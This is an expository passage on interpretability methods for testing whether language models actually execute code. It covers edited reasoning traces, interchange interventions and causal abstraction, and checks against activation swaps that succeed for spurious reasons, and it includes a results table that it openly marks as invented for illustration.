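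Silent correction persisted on newly written problems, so memorized answers can't fully explain it. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, perhaps because a line like "3 + 4 = 6" still contains the numbers needed to redo the sum. But the models rarely corrected their own mistakes. On unedited problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning was wrong 17.5% of the time, and only about one in nine of those cases ended in a right answer. An obvious planted error may therefore trigger checking that the model wouldn't otherwise do, although the problems it got wrong on its own were probably also harder.

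An edit can also have no effect because the model doesn't use that value, so a test needs more than one edit per program. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplication, then changed single values in its work. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4, the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471 instead of 59451, as the edit implies. But when the model was multiplying by 1, it copied the other number, and editing a carry had no effect.

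The ambiguity mostly goes away if the program is an altered version of a familiar one. With `>=` instead of `>` on line 4, the toy program returns 6 on [3, 1, 2]. If the total after the first number becomes 10, the possible procedures give three different answers:

- 13 if the model carries the edited value forward
- 6 if it corrects the edit by working from the code
- 5 if it falls back on the familiar program, which is a reversion

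The table shows **invented** results for four models on 100 altered programs, each with one edit. For model D, it separates the 50 programs with irregular loops from the 50 whose loops have a formula.

| Invented model | Carried forward | Corrected | Familiar answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 76 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 80 | 2 | 6 |
| D, irregular loops | 40 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
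| D, loops with a formula | 6 | 39 | 2 | 3 |

Model A's results would favor execution, and B's would favor pattern matching. Model D's would favor a mixture, provided the researchers had predicted the split. Model C clearly works from the code, but it could be repeating the steps or using a sound shortcut. The researchers could learn more by deleting the first number from C's prompt, leaving the edited total as the only record of it. If C now answers 13, it can execute from a written state and had been checking the trace before. If it can't continue, it probably wasn't using the trace as a record of the program's state.

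Another way to avoid correction is to tell the model about the change. *CTE-Bench* (2026) simulates six Python services that keep information between calls. In some scenarios, it overwrites part of the stored state midway, and the model has to predict the responses to later calls. These overwrites alter 2,476 of those responses. The test measures whether a model can carry a changed value forward when asked. The result is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on its own trace without being asked.

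The edited traces also need comparisons, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests five: a direct answer, the model's own trace, a correct trace, a minimally corrupted trace, and an irrelevant trace of the same length. The irrelevant trace shows how much of the benefit comes from extra text alone. With open weights, researchers can also block the answer's access to the prompt, as Jia and colleagues do. One of their scores became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer, but counting answers, as in the invented table, avoids that problem.

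Somov and colleagues' trace-editing experiment with Qwen3-235B used CRUXEval's original functions, so when the model didn't follow an edited trace, it could have recalled the answer, corrected the trace or run through the code afresh.

### Swapping state between two runs

The last test makes the corresponding edit inside the network. Take a program with two variables to calculate:

```
total = x + y
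answer = total * z
```

| Run | x | y | z | total | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Donor | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 35 |
| Recipient with the donor's total | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

A researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the program on both inputs and note the totals, 3 and 5.
2. Put the donor's total into the recipient's run and finish the program by hand. This gives 5 × 10 = 50.
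3. Run the network on both prompts and save its activations.
4. Copy the activations that supposedly hold the total from the donor's run into the recipient's, and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the network answers 50.

Steps 3 and 4 are an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching with a predicted result. The program is a *causal abstraction* of the network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that swapping a variable always gives the same output as swapping the matching part. In practice, researchers measure *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree.

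The execution account predicts an answer of 50. The pattern-matching account predicts that the answer stays at 30 if the copied activations encode only the kind of program, or becomes 35 if they encode the donor's expected result. A mixture of the two predicts 50 for some programs but not others. For example, a network that calculates x × z + y × z would get 10 + 20 = 30 on the recipient's input without computing the total x + y, so swapping that total could not produce 50.

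The same activations usually hold other information too, so researchers often swap only part of them:

new activations = P × donor + (I − P) × recipient

Here P selects the directions that carry the variable, and I − P leaves the rest unchanged. A common method, *distributed alignment search*, trains P until swaps produce the expected answers.

#### What the newest methods can do

Researchers normally have to write down the algorithm they think the network uses before they can calculate the expected answers. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four labels, and the rule is that the recipient should choose the option in the same position as the donor's choice. The method takes the donor's choice from the network itself,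 whether or not that choice is correct.

This is useful for studying wrong predictions, because the researcher wants the model's actual state, which may differ from the correct one. On 111 pairs of science questions where Gemma 2 2B got the donor's question wrong, swaps with this method transferred the wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% when the researchers had trained P on correct answers.

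The results were much weaker for the carry in two-digit addition, which is the variable most like a program variable. Even at the best layer, swaps gave the expected answer 46% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 64% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 26% for randomly chosen directions. The models may not compute a separate carry, or the method may have failed to find it. The method also requires a short list of possible answers, which is a limitation because a program can return almost anything.

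In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) ran a swap much like the one above. In one example, the donor prompt asks for Alice's job, and the answer is "doctor". The recipient prompt asks for Bob's city, and its table lists Alice as a lawyer in Lima. After the swap, "Lima" would mean that the copied activations specify whose record to read. "Doctor" would mean that they hold the donor's answer, and "lawyer" would mean that they hold both the person and the question. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 4 12B gave the answer corresponding to "Lima" every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 83.3% of the time.

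The researchers also found operations in the models for looking up a value, adding and comparing, using a separate task for each, and connected them to solve a new task. The combined operations look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the sum with a threshold. This gave the right answer 81% of the time in both Qwen and Gemma, while the same models were right about a third of the time when answering immediately. When the researchers redirected the lookup to another sensor, the answer changed to match the altered program in 99% of cases in Qwen and 92% in Gemma. But software outside the models calls each operation and supplies its inputs. The experiment therefore shows that these models contain parts that could execute a small program, but not whether they connect the parts this way by themselves.

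*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a program trace. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the current state after each of a series of moves. They then changed part of a state in the activations without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is what we would expect if the model simulates execution, although it had been trained specifically to write these states.

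#### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains this with a tiny network whose three activations are (x, 0, x) for any input x, and whose output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, so only the third matters.

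If the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 3, swapping only the average of the first two activations, while keeping the recipient's difference between them, changes the recipient's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the swap had moved x, but the swap actually turned on the second activation, which does nothing in an ordinary run.

Learned swaps are especially prone to such problems, because training rewards whatever changes the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared them with copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. In six small language models, a learned part changed the output significantly more than the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned part had an effect even though copying the whole state had no significant effect in the expected direction.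 Much of the excess came from changes in attention, which made the network look at places it would otherwise have mostly ignored. (The tasks involved grammar, facts and sentiment, not programs.)

They recommend a three-step check:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state, both alone and together with one other part of the same layer.
2. Attribute any effect beyond that to the training of the swap.
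3. If the whole state has no effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

This catches swaps that are too powerful, but it would miss the tiny network's problem, since copying its whole state also changes the output from 1 to 3. Researchers also need to check that the directions they swap vary in ordinary runs and that the network normally uses them. Chen, Zhang and Feng tested their method on two artificial networks with identical behavior, one that used the state in question and one that used a duplicate of it. Swapping the state changed the answer in all 64 cases in the first network and in none in the second. In Qwen and Gemma, swapping only the directions they had found changed the answer 89% to 99% of the time, while swapping everything else at that place almost never did.

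Copying the whole state has a drawback too, because it may also carry over properties the researcher didn't intend to move (*Beyond the Training Horizon*, 2026). The most obvious case is a swap that carries over the donor's finished answer. The two-variable program guards against this because such a swap would give 35 instead of 50.

Ordinary Python adds practical difficulties. To line up the activations, Abdelsalam and colleagues had to write pairs of programs that split into the same number of tokens in all four of their models. They also repeated their analysis without pairs whose answers the model barely distinguished before the patch, because a small change can look large in those pairs. They suggest using similar pairs to study loop bounds and branch conditions, which would bring the method closer to testing whether a general model executes code.
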